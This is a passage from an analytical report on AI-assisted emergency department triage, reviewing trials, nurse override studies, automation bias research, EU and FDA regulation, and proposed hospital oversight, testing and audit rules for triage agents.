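After adjusting for some of these differences, Levin and colleagues attributed a 15.6-minute reduction in length of stay, about 5 percent, to the tool. A stay that is 5 percent shorter makes room for only about 5 percent more patients, as their own model assumes, so nearly half the increase in visits must have another cause. They nevertheless credit the tool with making room for all the additional visits, and their estimate that the hospitals gained $12.6 million in operating margin depends on those visits. They also calculate that a hospital would break even on a tool that makes it 5 percent faster at a price of $66 per visit if it can fill the freed capacity with new patients at little extra cost, $8 if no more patients come but it can save on overtime and temporary staff, and under $5 if each new patient costs as much as the old ones.

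Employees of Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, both medical technology companies, helped write the economic study, as did Taylor. This doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent team should repeat the study with hospitals that start using the tool in random order.

Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who often disagreed did worse than it on every measure. A nurse who always agreed could only match the tool, so the nurses who outperformed it must have disagreed mostly when it was wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that these nurses may already have been better at triage. The nurses may also have seen more straightforward patients, whom a nurse and a tool would both tend to triage correctly.

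### Other trials

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits. A computer divided 18,000 adults at a Turkish public hospital equally among triage with the ESI, the Manchester system and Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category. Complications occurred in 4.4 percent of patients triaged with Infermedica, 7.2 percent with the ESI and 10.3 percent with Manchester. The odds of dying in the department were 0.39 times as high with Infermedica as with Manchester (interval 0.32 to 0.47).

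These figures are not believable as effects of triage. An interval that narrow requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 375 in the Manchester group, about 6 percent of its 6,000 patients. Yet the study excluded everyone who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment, and it counted only deaths during the emergency visit. The groups also differed in how many patients had normal vital signs and mild symptoms, although random allocation should have made them similar. Boğa calls the study randomized in some places and observational in others. The ethics committee approved it seven months after data collection ended, on the basis that it involved no intervention beyond standard care.

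Results were less encouraging when Ontario introduced province-wide software that guides nurses through the Canadian scale with fixed rules. McLeod (2021), in *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission*, reports little effect on admissions, on how long patients waited for a doctor or on how many left without being seen. As in the American study, patients moved to less urgent levels. Admission rates then rose at levels 3 and 4, as would happen if some sicker patients had moved down into those levels. McLeod says it is unknown whether the new levels were appropriate.

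There is even less evidence about language models. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, ChatGPT and emergency doctors triaged the same patients and agreed on 85.6 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.78. A study that compares two separate readers can't show what a nurse would do with ChatGPT's answer. The review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found only six studies of AI triage, all observational, cross-sectional or about developing a system. No randomized trial of nurses triaging with a language model seems to have appeared yet.

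### When nurses change the computer's level

Some Canadian nurses have worked with computer-generated triage levels since at least 2003, and Dutch telephone nurses have done so since 2011. The software applies written rules to what the nurse enters, and the nurse can change the result.

The largest study, summarized in Physician's Weekly, covered 229,744 adults at a Canadian hospital. Nurses changed the computer's triage level for 8.5 percent of them, usually to a more urgent one. The researchers compared these patients' outcomes by the computer's level and by the nurse's. Patients whom nurses had put at levels 4 and 5 were less likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive care consultation than those whom the computer had put there. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common among the patients nurses had put there as among those the computer had. So the nurses mostly changed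 the level of the right patients. Some of the difference in admissions may have arisen because doctors treat a level 2 patient differently, but that is less likely to explain the difference in deaths. The comparison leaves out the 91.5 percent of patients whose level nobody changed, so it can't show how many of the computer's errors the nurses missed.

Dutch telephone nurses overruled their software far more often, in 42.6 percent of calls, and often after asking a doctor. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, listened to calls from 1,269 people with possible stroke symptoms. Half had had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, in which the symptoms pass but a stroke may follow. The nurses' changes raised sensitivity for strokes and other life-threatening events from 72 to 86 percent and lowered specificity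 from 48 to 40 percent. This was a very good trade, with about 97 more serious cases found and about 46 more false alarms.

Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, found that the override rate depends on who uses the software. At a busy Canadian hospital, the nurse on duty triaged each patient with the software, and a research nurse then did the same independently. The research nurses changed the computer's level about four times as often as the duty nurses, mostly to a less urgent one. Dong and colleagues later suggested that the duty nurses had felt more pressure in an overcrowded department and were less willing to spend time overriding the software, which let them enter a reason for each change. The study had only two research nurses, and they may also have felt more expert.

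| Study | Levels changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, duty nurses | 2.2% | none clear |
| Dong and colleagues, research nurses | 9.1% | less urgent |
| Physician's Weekly | 8.5% | more urgent |
| Erkelens and colleagues | 42.6% | more urgent |

An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence about safety. A low rate could mean that the software is nearly always right, or that nurses are too busy to correct it.

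### Why a second reader may add little

If a nurse and an AI system each miss a third of critically ill patients, the two together will miss very few only if they rarely miss the same patients.

Suppose each misses a share *p* of the critically ill. If their errors are independent, both miss the same patient with probability *p*². If their errors tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

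Here *r* is the correlation between the nurse's misses and the AI's, which is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always miss the same patients. The Californian nurses in the study by Sax and colleagues rated 34 percent of critically ill patients as less urgent than level 2. If an AI system also missed 34 percent and *r* were 0.5, then 0.34² + 0.5 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 22.8 percent, of these patients would be missed by both.

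This is the pair's miss rate only if a patient counts as urgent when either the nurse or the AI flags the patient as urgent. If both have to agree, adding the AI makes undertriage worse. The table shows both rules. The last column assumes that the AI also matches these nurses' specificity of 83.4 percent, and that false alarms coincide to the same degree.

| Correlation | Critically ill missed, either can raise the alarm | Critically ill missed, both must agree | Other patients flagged, either can raise the alarm |
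|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% | 56.4% | 30.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 45.2% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 16.6% |

Most hospitals use neither rule, because the nurse sees the AI's level and then decides. If their errors were independent, only the AI would catch 22.4 percent of critically ill patients, and only the nurse would catch another 22.4 percent. If she accepted half of the AI's correct alarms, the miss rate would fall from 34 to 22.8 percent, the same as with a correlation of 0.5. But a reassuring level from the AI might also persuade her to downgrade a fifth of the patients whom only she would have caught, raising the miss rate to 27.3 percent. If she deferred to the AI equally often in both directions, the pair would do no better than the nurse alone.

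A nurse and an AI are more likely to make independent errors when they have different information, for instance when a risk score also includes data from the patient's pharmacy record. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* proposes using a system that processes nurses' notes to flag triage levels that differ from its own. Because it relies on those notes, the system can catch a wrong conclusion drawn from the facts in them, but not an error caused by facts the nurse never learned.

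Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, tested what nurses' predictions add to a computer model's. At six New York hospitals, 574 nurses predicted at the end of triage whether each patient would be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 86.7 percent. Combining the two by vote gave 86.2 percent accuracy, slightly lower than the model alone.

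Nurses may still have something to add despite this result. The model already used the ESI level and notes that nurses had recorded, so it had much of their judgment. A prediction of admission also required more than half the votes, so a nurse who was alone in predicting it couldn't change the outcome of the vote. And overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right about 80 percent of the time.

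### Twenty false alarms for each true one

Letting either the nurse or the AI raise the alarm adds work for the nurse. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, 3 percent of them critically ill, and uses an AI system that is as accurate as the Californian nurses, with errors correlated at 0.5 with the nurse's. The system would flag about 14 patients a day whom the nurse had put at level 3 or below. Roughly two of those flagged every three days would be critically ill, so there would be about 20 false alarms for each true one. The ratio is the same at any correlation below 1, because correlated errors reduce true and false alarms by the same proportion. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, since a patient in severe pain may belong at level 2 without being critically ill.

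Fourteen alarms a day is manageable, but a nurse who has just seen 20 false ones has good reason to expect the next to be false. Alarms are also less useful if she can't tell what caused them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a chest sensor that UC Davis Health introduced in a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 to track patients' vital signs. It often produced alerts that nurses found hard to interpret, and one nurse with 17 years at the hospital said they gave her little she could act on. One unit's experience with a different kind of device is weak evidence about triage, but an alarm that displayed "takes a beta blocker, so the pulse may be misleading" would clearly help Mrs. Doyle's nurse more than "level 2" alone.

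### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, such as following wrong advice, from errors of omission, such as failing to act because the system didn't prompt the clinician. A nurse who lowers Mrs. Doyle from level 2 to level 4 to match the screen makes an error of commission. If she doesn't ask about chills because the screen shows level 4, she makes an error of omission, and no record will show it.

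Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this in triage nurses. The clearest related experiment used mammograms, which radiologists also sort into numbered categories. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

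| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved unaided. The share of wrong suggestions was also high. A tool that is wrong less often would mislead nurses on fewer patients, but would give them less reason to check its suggestions.

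Similar errors occur in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in a tenth of all cases. That is a serious failure rate, but clinicians still rejected about three quarters of the wrong labels. They could look at the tracing itself, as a triage nurse can look at the patient.

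People may also learn a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers classified simulated tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI gave some of them the right answer for 50 of 60 samples and the wrong answer for every sample with 40 percent dark cells. These volunteers made more errors on the 40 percent samples than people without the AI, and continued to do so after the AI was removed. They had only just learned the task, so an experienced nurse might be harder to mislead. A new nurse who learns triage with a tool that underrates infections in patients on beta blockers could keep underrating them at her next hospital.

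Even an AI tool that is always right could weaken nurses' triage skills if they stopped making the judgments themselves, which would matter whenever the system went down. No study seems to have measured how accurately nurses triage unaided after months of using an AI tool. A hospital could find out by giving its nurses the same written cases before introducing the tool and again a year later.

### Should the nurse decide before seeing the AI's level?

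One way to limit automation bias is to hide the AI's triage level until the nurse has recorded her own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an online experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty and received wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were less accurate when the advice came before their own judgment than when it came after.

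The volunteers were not professionals and nobody's health was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to triage. The test also used wrong advice, so it doesn't show what happens when the advice is right. A nurse who has already entered level 4 may anchor on her own choice and dismiss a correct alarm. In the American study, nurses saw the tool's level before assigning their own, and no triage trial seems to have compared this with showing it afterwards.

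A stronger practical reason to record the nurse's level first is that otherwise a hospital can't tell whether she agreed with the AI or deferred to it, and can't estimate the correlation between their errors. With both levels and the patient's later outcome, it can count how many critically ill patients only the nurse caught, how many only the AI caught, and how often she changed her mind in the wrong direction. Recording her level first takes a few seconds per patient, but some nurses will skip the step if the software lets them. In New York, the prediction was missing for 13 percent of visits even though the hospitals required a yes or no for every patient.

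### Is human review only nominal?

Critics of human review argue that a nurse who approves an AI's triage level often hasn't checked it. She has a few minutes per patient, agreeing takes one click, and an override may need an explanation. If the AI interviewed the patient, she may have only its summary. The duty nurses in the study by Dong and colleagues changed about one level in 45. In interviews for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses in China saw the value of AI triage at peak hours but were vague about their own responsibilities when using it. The hospital can still point to the nurse who approved the level if the patient is harmed.

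The override studies show this isn't inevitable. Canadian nurses overrode only one in 12 triage levels, but their changes matched what later happened to the patients. Dutch nurses found many strokes that the software had rated as less urgent. Both groups could question the patient, and many of the Dutch nurses could also consult a doctor.

A nurse can also influence the triage level through the information she enters, without overriding the software. When duty nurses and research nurses in Dong's study used the same software on the same patients, their weighted kappa was only 0.55 at first and 0.65 after further training. The software applied the same rules each time and nurses rarely overrode it, so most of the disagreement must have come from what they entered, such as the complaint or pain score. A nurse using this kind of tool makes most of her decisions before the software assigns a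 level. If an AI agent chooses the questions and records the answers instead, she loses that influence and can change the level only by overriding it, which the duty nurses rarely did.

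## What oversight should hospitals require?

Laws and professional bodies mostly require that a person stay in charge of AI triage, but they leave hospitals to work out how that person would notice a wrong triage level. A busy nurse who can accept the AI's level with one click may miss the error. The failures described so far suggest more specific rules, most of which would take little nursing time.

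### The legal minimum in late 2026

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

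These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, delayed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, has until August 2028 (FinTech Global, *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*). Triage software can fall into both categories, so a hospital should ask its supplier which date applies. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification discuss triage systems (RAPS, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). The Commission published them in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

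In the United States, the main question is whether a product is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's nonbinding interpretation of them. Roughly, exempt software doesn't analyze images or continuous signals, works from ordinary medical information, gives health professionals recommendations rather than directives, and lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation.

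Triage tools are most likely to fail the last condition. The FDA (2026) does not exempt software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Its examples of devices include an alarm for sepsis or stroke, an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke center, and software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. The last example would cover many risk scores for the waiting room. Software that advises patients isn't exempt either, so a pre-arrival adviser could be a device even if the same model was not one when advising a nurse.

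No tool in the FDA's examples proposes an ESI level. At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that an acute care setting alone doesn't make software a device, and that a language model can be exempt if the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. A supplier could therefore argue that a nurse has time to review a tool's choice between level 4 and level 5. The argument is much weaker for a tool that also separates level 2 from level 3. Hospitals should read the supplier's statement of intended use, because a product labeled as unsuitable for time-critical decisions is unsuitable for triage.

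The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating patients. DCB0160, a safety standard for the NHS in England, requires hospitals to keep a hazard log for the clinical software they use. Even without more detailed rules, 16 percent of UK doctors used AI tools in clinical practice every day, according to a Royal College of Physicians snapshot cited in The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026). The article argues that a doctor's ability to override a suggestion is not in itself a safety system, because someone still has to choose the tools, spot the harm they cause and take responsibility when they fail.

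### What nurses and doctors want

*Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025) sets out the Emergency Nurses Association's position that validated AI programs may support triage but can't replace the judgment and "real-time involvement" of a competent triage clinician. That would rule out an agent that assigns triage levels a nurse doesn't check until the next morning. The association also wants human triage clinicians to have at least a year of emergency experience and, however experienced they are, to have their work checked regularly through observation and record review. A hospital could reasonably require the same regular checks for software.

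The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Statement of Principles* (2026), which several emergency medicine organizations endorsed in July, also calls for independent validation and monitoring in real use, along with a "physician-led governance framework". Yet *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), from the same college and the Emergency Nurses Association, describes triage as primarily nurse-led, and the American Nurses Association (2026) has called for nurse-led guardrails on AI. Nurses have the stronger claim to a leading role in overseeing triage agents because they would have to catch the agents' mistakes during the shift.

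The joint policy also warns that routine screening questions at triage cause preventable delays. A supplier can easily add such questions to an interviewing agent because each one costs it almost nothing. The agent should ask Mrs. Doyle about chills, which could change her triage level, and save for later any questions that couldn't affect anyone's place in the queue.

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, is much more hostile and has called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. Its *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* argues that nobody should ever automate the hands-on work of care and that relying on AI will erode nurses' judgment. The union's best-known evidence is a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses (summarized in Advisory Board, 2024). Half worked for employers that used algorithms to calculate how ill patients were and how much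 nursing they needed, and 69 percent of this group said that their own assessments differed from the computer's.

The survey is weak evidence about triage. The scores it covered measure patients' need for nursing care, not their triage level, and the members of a union that campaigns against AI are not a random sample of nurses. A disagreement also doesn't show who was right. But the research fits well with one demand in the union's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (National Nurses United, 2024), the right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The duty nurses in the study by Dong and colleagues already overrode the computer very rarely, and a nurse who feared a reprimand would have even more reason to leave a wrong level uncorrected.

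### Tests with conversations and repeated cases

A supplier's accuracy figure for finished records is a poor guide to how its agent will perform partway through an interview. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested did much worse on simulated conversations than on finished records. A hospital should therefore test the agent on conversations from its own department.

A hospital could record 200 triage interviews with the patients' consent and have the agent assign a triage level after the first few exchanges, halfway through and at the end. Two experienced nurses would each assign a level from the full transcript and the vital signs, without seeing the agent's answers. At three minutes per transcript, this would take the nurses 20 hours in total. If the agent were correct for 80 percent of patients, the margin of error would be between 5 and 6 percentage points.

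Recorded interviews will include few of the sickest patients, because they can't be interviewed, so the hospital would have to add written cases. These should include misleading details from earlier research, such as an infected patient taking a beta blocker or a husband who thinks nothing is wrong. An agent that asks its own questions also needs to be tested with actors or simulated patients, because a transcript contains only the questions someone else asked.

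The repeatability study can use the same cases. Running 60 of them 20 times each gives 1,200 triages, which takes computing time but hardly any staff time. The hospital should look mainly at how often the agent rates a level 2 patient as level 3, since that sends the patient to the waiting room. Twenty correct answers in a row on one case are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that gets the case wrong 14 percent of the time would still get all 20 right about 5 percent of the time. For the most dangerous cases, 300 runs without an error would support an error rate below 1 percent.

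The hospital can use the study's results as a baseline for noticing when the supplier has changed the model, but they can't show whether the agent is right.

### How many patients a silent trial needs

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the agent on live patients without showing its output to the staff, then compares its levels with what happened to the patients. The trial has to be long enough to include a reasonable number of critically ill patients. If an agent misses a share *m* of them, the chance that it misses none of *n* such patients is:

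chance of no misses = (1 − m)ⁿ

An agent that misses 5 percent of critically ill patients has a 4.8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of missing none in a group of 59. So if an agent misses none of 59 critically ill patients, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the agent's true miss rate is below 5 percent. If 1 percent of patients are critically ill, finding 59 of them takes about 5,900 visits, or a month in a department with 200 visits a day. Critically ill patients don't arrive at a steady rate, so a hospital that wants a 90 percent chance of seeing at least 59 should plan for about 7,000 visits.

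A test that allows no misses is also likely to reject good agents. An agent that misses only 1 percent of critically ill patients would pass 55 percent of the time. The hospital can allow a few misses if it decides the number in advance and runs a longer trial. Passing the trial in any row of this table supports the same conclusion, with 95 percent confidence, that the agent's miss rate is below 5 percent.

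| Misses allowed | Critically ill patients needed | Visits if 1 percent are critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 |
| 3 | 153 | 15,300 |
| 5 | 208 | 20,800 |

Nurses would fail all of these tests, since they miss between a fifth and a third of critically ill patients in the larger studies. It makes sense to require a miss rate of no more than 5 percent from an agent whose triage levels take effect without a nurse's involvement. An agent that can only raise the alarm doesn't have to meet that standard, because a patient it misses still has the triage level the nurse assigned.

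The better test for an agent of that kind is to compare it with the nurses on the same patients. Suppose the nurses miss 34 percent of the critically ill and the agent misses 24 percent, with 16 percent missed by both. A trial would need about 200 critically ill patients to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the agent misses fewer. Under the broad Californian definition, which counts about 3 percent of patients as critically ill, that would take about 6,700 visits, or five weeks. Under a definition that covers 1 percent of patients, it would take more than three months.

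The trial puts some patients at risk because staff don't see the agent's correct alarms. In this example, the agent would flag 36 of the 200 critically ill patients whom the nurses had missed. Undertriaged high-urgency patients in California received care only 8 minutes late on average, so the delay would probably do little harm to most of the 36, but it could seriously harm a few. A reasonable compromise is to have a doctor outside the triage area immediately review the largest disagreements, such as a patient whom the agent puts at level 1 and the nurse at level 4. The trial is then no longer completely silent, so the hospital should analyze those patients separately.

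Even a successful trial provides almost no evidence about how the agent handles rare combinations of symptoms. A sample of 59 critically ill patients may include only one whose beta blocker hid a fast pulse, or none. The trial also can't show that the agent is safe for each group of patients. Testing the agent to the same standard on a group that makes up a tenth of visits would take 59,000 visits. An interviewing agent is also hard to test silently, because it has to question patients who have already answered a nurse, and the sickest won't be available.

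Ashour and El-Banna want still more before routine use, including trials at several hospitals, checks of how well predicted risks match outcomes in each patient group, and a formal economic evaluation. Few hospitals could do all of this alone, but a hospital can't rely entirely on trials elsewhere, since departments differ in their patients, record-keeping and nurses' habits. *Understanding and Addressing Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a primer for emergency physicians, also gives physicians a role in validating systems locally.

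### Rules for the shift

The nurse should enter her own triage level before she sees the agent's. This limits automation bias, which the FDA expects to be worse in urgent situations because people have less time to consider other information. It also gives the hospital separate levels from the nurse and the agent for later audits. If this step takes five seconds per patient, it adds about 17 minutes a day in a department with 200 daily visits.

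The rule takes more nursing time when an agent interviews patients before the nurse meets them. She can't form an independent opinion from the agent's summary, so she needs to see each patient herself. Even one minute per patient is more than three hours a day, which offsets part of the time the agent was meant to save.

The agent should be able to raise a patient's urgency on its own but not lower it. The Emergency Nurses Association applies a similar rule to nurses, who may change an assigned ESI level to a more urgent one but not to a less urgent one. A wrong increase makes other patients wait somewhat longer, but a wrong decrease can delay treatment for someone with sepsis.

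The main objection is that overtriage accumulates. Proehl cites research in which AI tended to overtriage, which could delay care for truly urgent patients. In the previous section's example of a department with 200 visits a day, the nurses alone would put about 36 patients a day at level 1 or 2. If every increase took effect permanently, there would be about 50, and very few of the additional patients would be critically ill. If a department could promptly treat only 36 such patients, some of the 50 would wait longer.

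An increase should therefore be provisional. It moves the patient to the front of the line for a second look, and the nurse then confirms or cancels the increase. Fourteen three-minute second looks a day take 42 minutes. The screen should show which fact triggered the increase, so that the nurse can check that fact instead of starting again.

A strict version of the rule would also give up a benefit. In the three American departments that Taylor and colleagues studied, nurses using the tool put more patients at levels 4 and 5, and stays became shorter. Moving patients to less urgent levels may have caused part of that improvement. A hospital can keep some of it by letting the agent propose a less urgent level that takes effect only if the nurse agrees. The agent should not do this for patients the nurse has put at level 1 or 2, where following bad advice would do the most harm.

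When vital signs are missing, the agent should flag the gap and leave the triage level to the nurse. In the test by Aljohani and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with nurses more often without vital signs, but it also undertriaged more of the level 2 children. An agent that assigned levels without vital signs could therefore score higher on agreement and still be more dangerous. The agent should respond similarly to a missing medication list, at least for patients with a possible infection, because a normal pulse is less reassuring in someone who may be taking a beta blocker.

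Requiring a full set of vital signs before the agent can assign any triage level would often stop it from working on crowded nights, when nurses skip the most readings. Hospitals could solve most of this problem by requiring the full set only for low-urgency levels. The agent could then still raise the alarm about chest pain without a temperature. If nurses now skip readings for 20 patients a day and need two minutes per patient to take them, the requirement would add 40 minutes of work a day.

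Staff also have to reassess the people who are waiting. *Triage Time Bomb* (Washington, 2004) describes a child with fever, vomiting and diarrhea. The triage nurse asked a doctor about a medicine for the fever, and the doctor told her to bring the child in immediately. The charge nurse then told her to wait because there weren't enough staff. The parent took the child to another hospital, where the child arrived in full arrest.

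A more accurate triage level wouldn't have helped, because the doctor had already recognized the urgency. Washington argues that crowding should not change decisions about when it is safe to delay care, and that an unstable patient is better off in an overcrowded treatment area than in a waiting room. A hospital that buys an AI agent still needs a rule about who can refuse a bed to an urgent patient. It should also follow up with patients who leave without seeing a doctor. In one study Washington cites, 11 percent of such patients at a public hospital needed emergency admission somewhere within a week.

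An agent can ask everyone in the waiting room every half hour whether anything has changed, which no nurse has time to do. But someone has to measure vital signs again, because an agent that rereads the old ones will probably reach the same conclusion. If 100 patients a day wait long enough to need one reassessment, and each reassessment takes three minutes, that is five hours of nursing time a day.

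| Rule | Assumption | Nursing time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters her level first | 5 seconds for each of 200 patients | 17 min |
| Second look after an increase | 3 minutes for each of 14 patients | 42 min |
| Full vital signs | 2 minutes for each of 20 patients | 40 min |
| Reassessment in the waiting room | 3 minutes for each of 100 patients | 300 min |

Reassessment accounts for three quarters of the total, and hospitals should do it whether or not they use AI. The other three rules take 99 minutes. If nursing costs $60 an hour, they add about 50 cents per visit. The lowest break-even price that Levin and colleagues estimated was just under $5 per visit, so these rules would not make a useful tool unaffordable. For an interviewing agent, the extra minute with every patient would add another dollar per visit.

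### Audits by workload and patient group

A hospital should keep measuring undertriage after it installs an AI triage agent, because the nurses, the patients and the model can all change. An overall rate can make the problem seem small. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) points out that the 3.3 percent undertriage rate in California meant that 176,131 patients were undertriaged.

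Each audit should compare triage decisions from quiet and crowded periods, so the software has to store the number of patients per bed with every decision. Life-saving treatments are a better standard for this comparison than admissions, because doctors admit more people when the department is full. The evidence on crowding is mixed, so the audit may well find no difference, in which case the hospital can look for problems elsewhere.

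Comparing groups of patients takes longer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like the one between Black and white patients in California (4.0 and 3.1 percent undertriaged), a hospital would need about 4,000 visits by a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. At 200 visits a day in total, that would take nearly seven months. Small hospitals would have to pool their data. Swapping a patient's sex or race in written cases is faster, but it tests only the software, not what nurses do with its advice.

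Basu also worries about patients who don't describe their illness in terms the software recognizes, such as a woman who says only that she feels "just off". Hospitals don't usually record how clearly someone speaks, so an audit by race and sex could miss this problem completely. It would help to record whether the patient used an interpreter and to have a clinician listen to some of the interviews in which the agent assigned level 4 or 5.

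### Updates, incidents and outages

The hospital should rerun the 1,200 repeated triages for every model update. It should also run a few of the cases every day, because Suzuki found that a model's answers can change while its name stays the same. This testing costs little, but the hospital needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available during the tests.

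A full silent trial after every update would be impractical. If the supplier updates the model every two months and each trial takes five weeks, the agent would be in trials more than half the time. Newer models are often better, and delaying an update prolongs errors that the supplier has already fixed. A hospital could instead repeat the silent trial only when the supplier replaces the model entirely, or when the repeated cases show more undertriage than before.

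Incident reports can reveal the rare errors that audits miss. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same agent, and each sees one patient a year with a combination of symptoms that the agent always undertriages. If the hospitals reported every case to one place, ten cases would accumulate in 18 days. If staff reported only one case in ten, it would take six months. Staff should also report questions that the agent failed to ask, since the triage note does not show that they were missed.

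Staff will report more if they don't expect to take the blame. The American College of Emergency Physicians and the other organizations behind the July statement want clinicians, vendors and institutions to share accountability for patient outcomes that AI influences. A vendor may prefer a contract that makes the nurse solely responsible because she approved the triage level. A hospital should refuse that clause, since she can't be responsible for facts the agent never showed her.

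The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it switch the agent off. For example, if the silent trial found that the agent misses 20 percent of critically ill patients, a department that sees 60 such patients a month should expect about 12 misses. If the hospital suspends the agent whenever a month has 19 or more misses, an agent whose miss rate hasn't changed would trigger the rule in about 2 percent of months, or at least once in nearly one year out of four. An agent whose miss rate had risen to 35 percent would trigger it in about three months out of four. A lower limit would detect problems sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

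Outages and needless suspensions of the agent do little harm if nurses still triage every patient themselves, but they are much more serious if the hospital has cut its triage staff to pay for the software. A fallback plan needs enough nurses on each shift to triage by hand, which means giving up some of the savings that a supplier may have promised. Those nurses also need to still be good at triage. Working one shift a month without the agent would keep them in practice and show whether their accuracy had slipped, though it would mean losing the agent's help for about 1 percent of the time.

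### Loosening the rules in stages

A hospital can start with the strictest rules and loosen them in stages as evidence accumulates. For example, if an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

Those numbers would be reasonable for acne. If the physician finds no serious errors among 500 patients, the true rate is probably below 0.6 percent, and a bad choice of cream rarely does lasting harm. The same numbers would be far too small for triage. If 1 percent of patients are critically ill, 500 patients include about five, and missing none of them would show only that the miss rate is probably below 45 percent. A triage program should therefore count critically ill patients, not all patients, when deciding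 whether to move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | produces levels that staff don't see | fewer misses than the nurses among about 200 critically ill patients |
| 2 | raises levels, and a nurse takes a second look | at most 3 misses by the agent's own levels among 153 critically ill patients |
| 3 | sets the level for a short list of minor complaints with full vital signs, and a nurse sees each patient soon afterward | no misses among 59 critically ill patients with those complaints |
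| 4 | sets the level for the same complaints, and a nurse checks a weekly sample | none, but the audits and stopping rules still apply |

A single hospital would struggle to reach stage 4. Perhaps one patient in 1,000 with a minor complaint is critically ill, so finding 59 would take 59,000 visits. A hospital that sees 60 patients with minor complaints a day would need more than two and a half years, and the supplier would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Twenty similar hospitals using the same version could find 59 in seven weeks. Stage 4 would also conflict with the Emergency Nurses Association's position, which requires a clinician to be involved in real time. For now, the published evidence could support most hospitals in going only as far as stage 2.

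Critics can fairly object that such caution assumes a hospital has enough nurses. Where one nurse faces 40 new arrivals, patients may wait an hour for any assessment unless an agent works unsupervised. Strict review would then delay assessments that could save lives, and it makes little sense to compare the agent with a careful nurse who isn't available.

This is a good argument for using an agent earlier in the visit, but a weaker one for letting it lower a patient's urgency rating. An agent could question all 40 people while they wait and move the most worrying cases to the front of the nurse's line. Patients would benefit from its speed, and none would miss an assessment because of its advice. Someone it overlooked might wait longer as others moved ahead, so the department would need to set a maximum wait, after which the nurse sees the patient whatever the agent's ranking.

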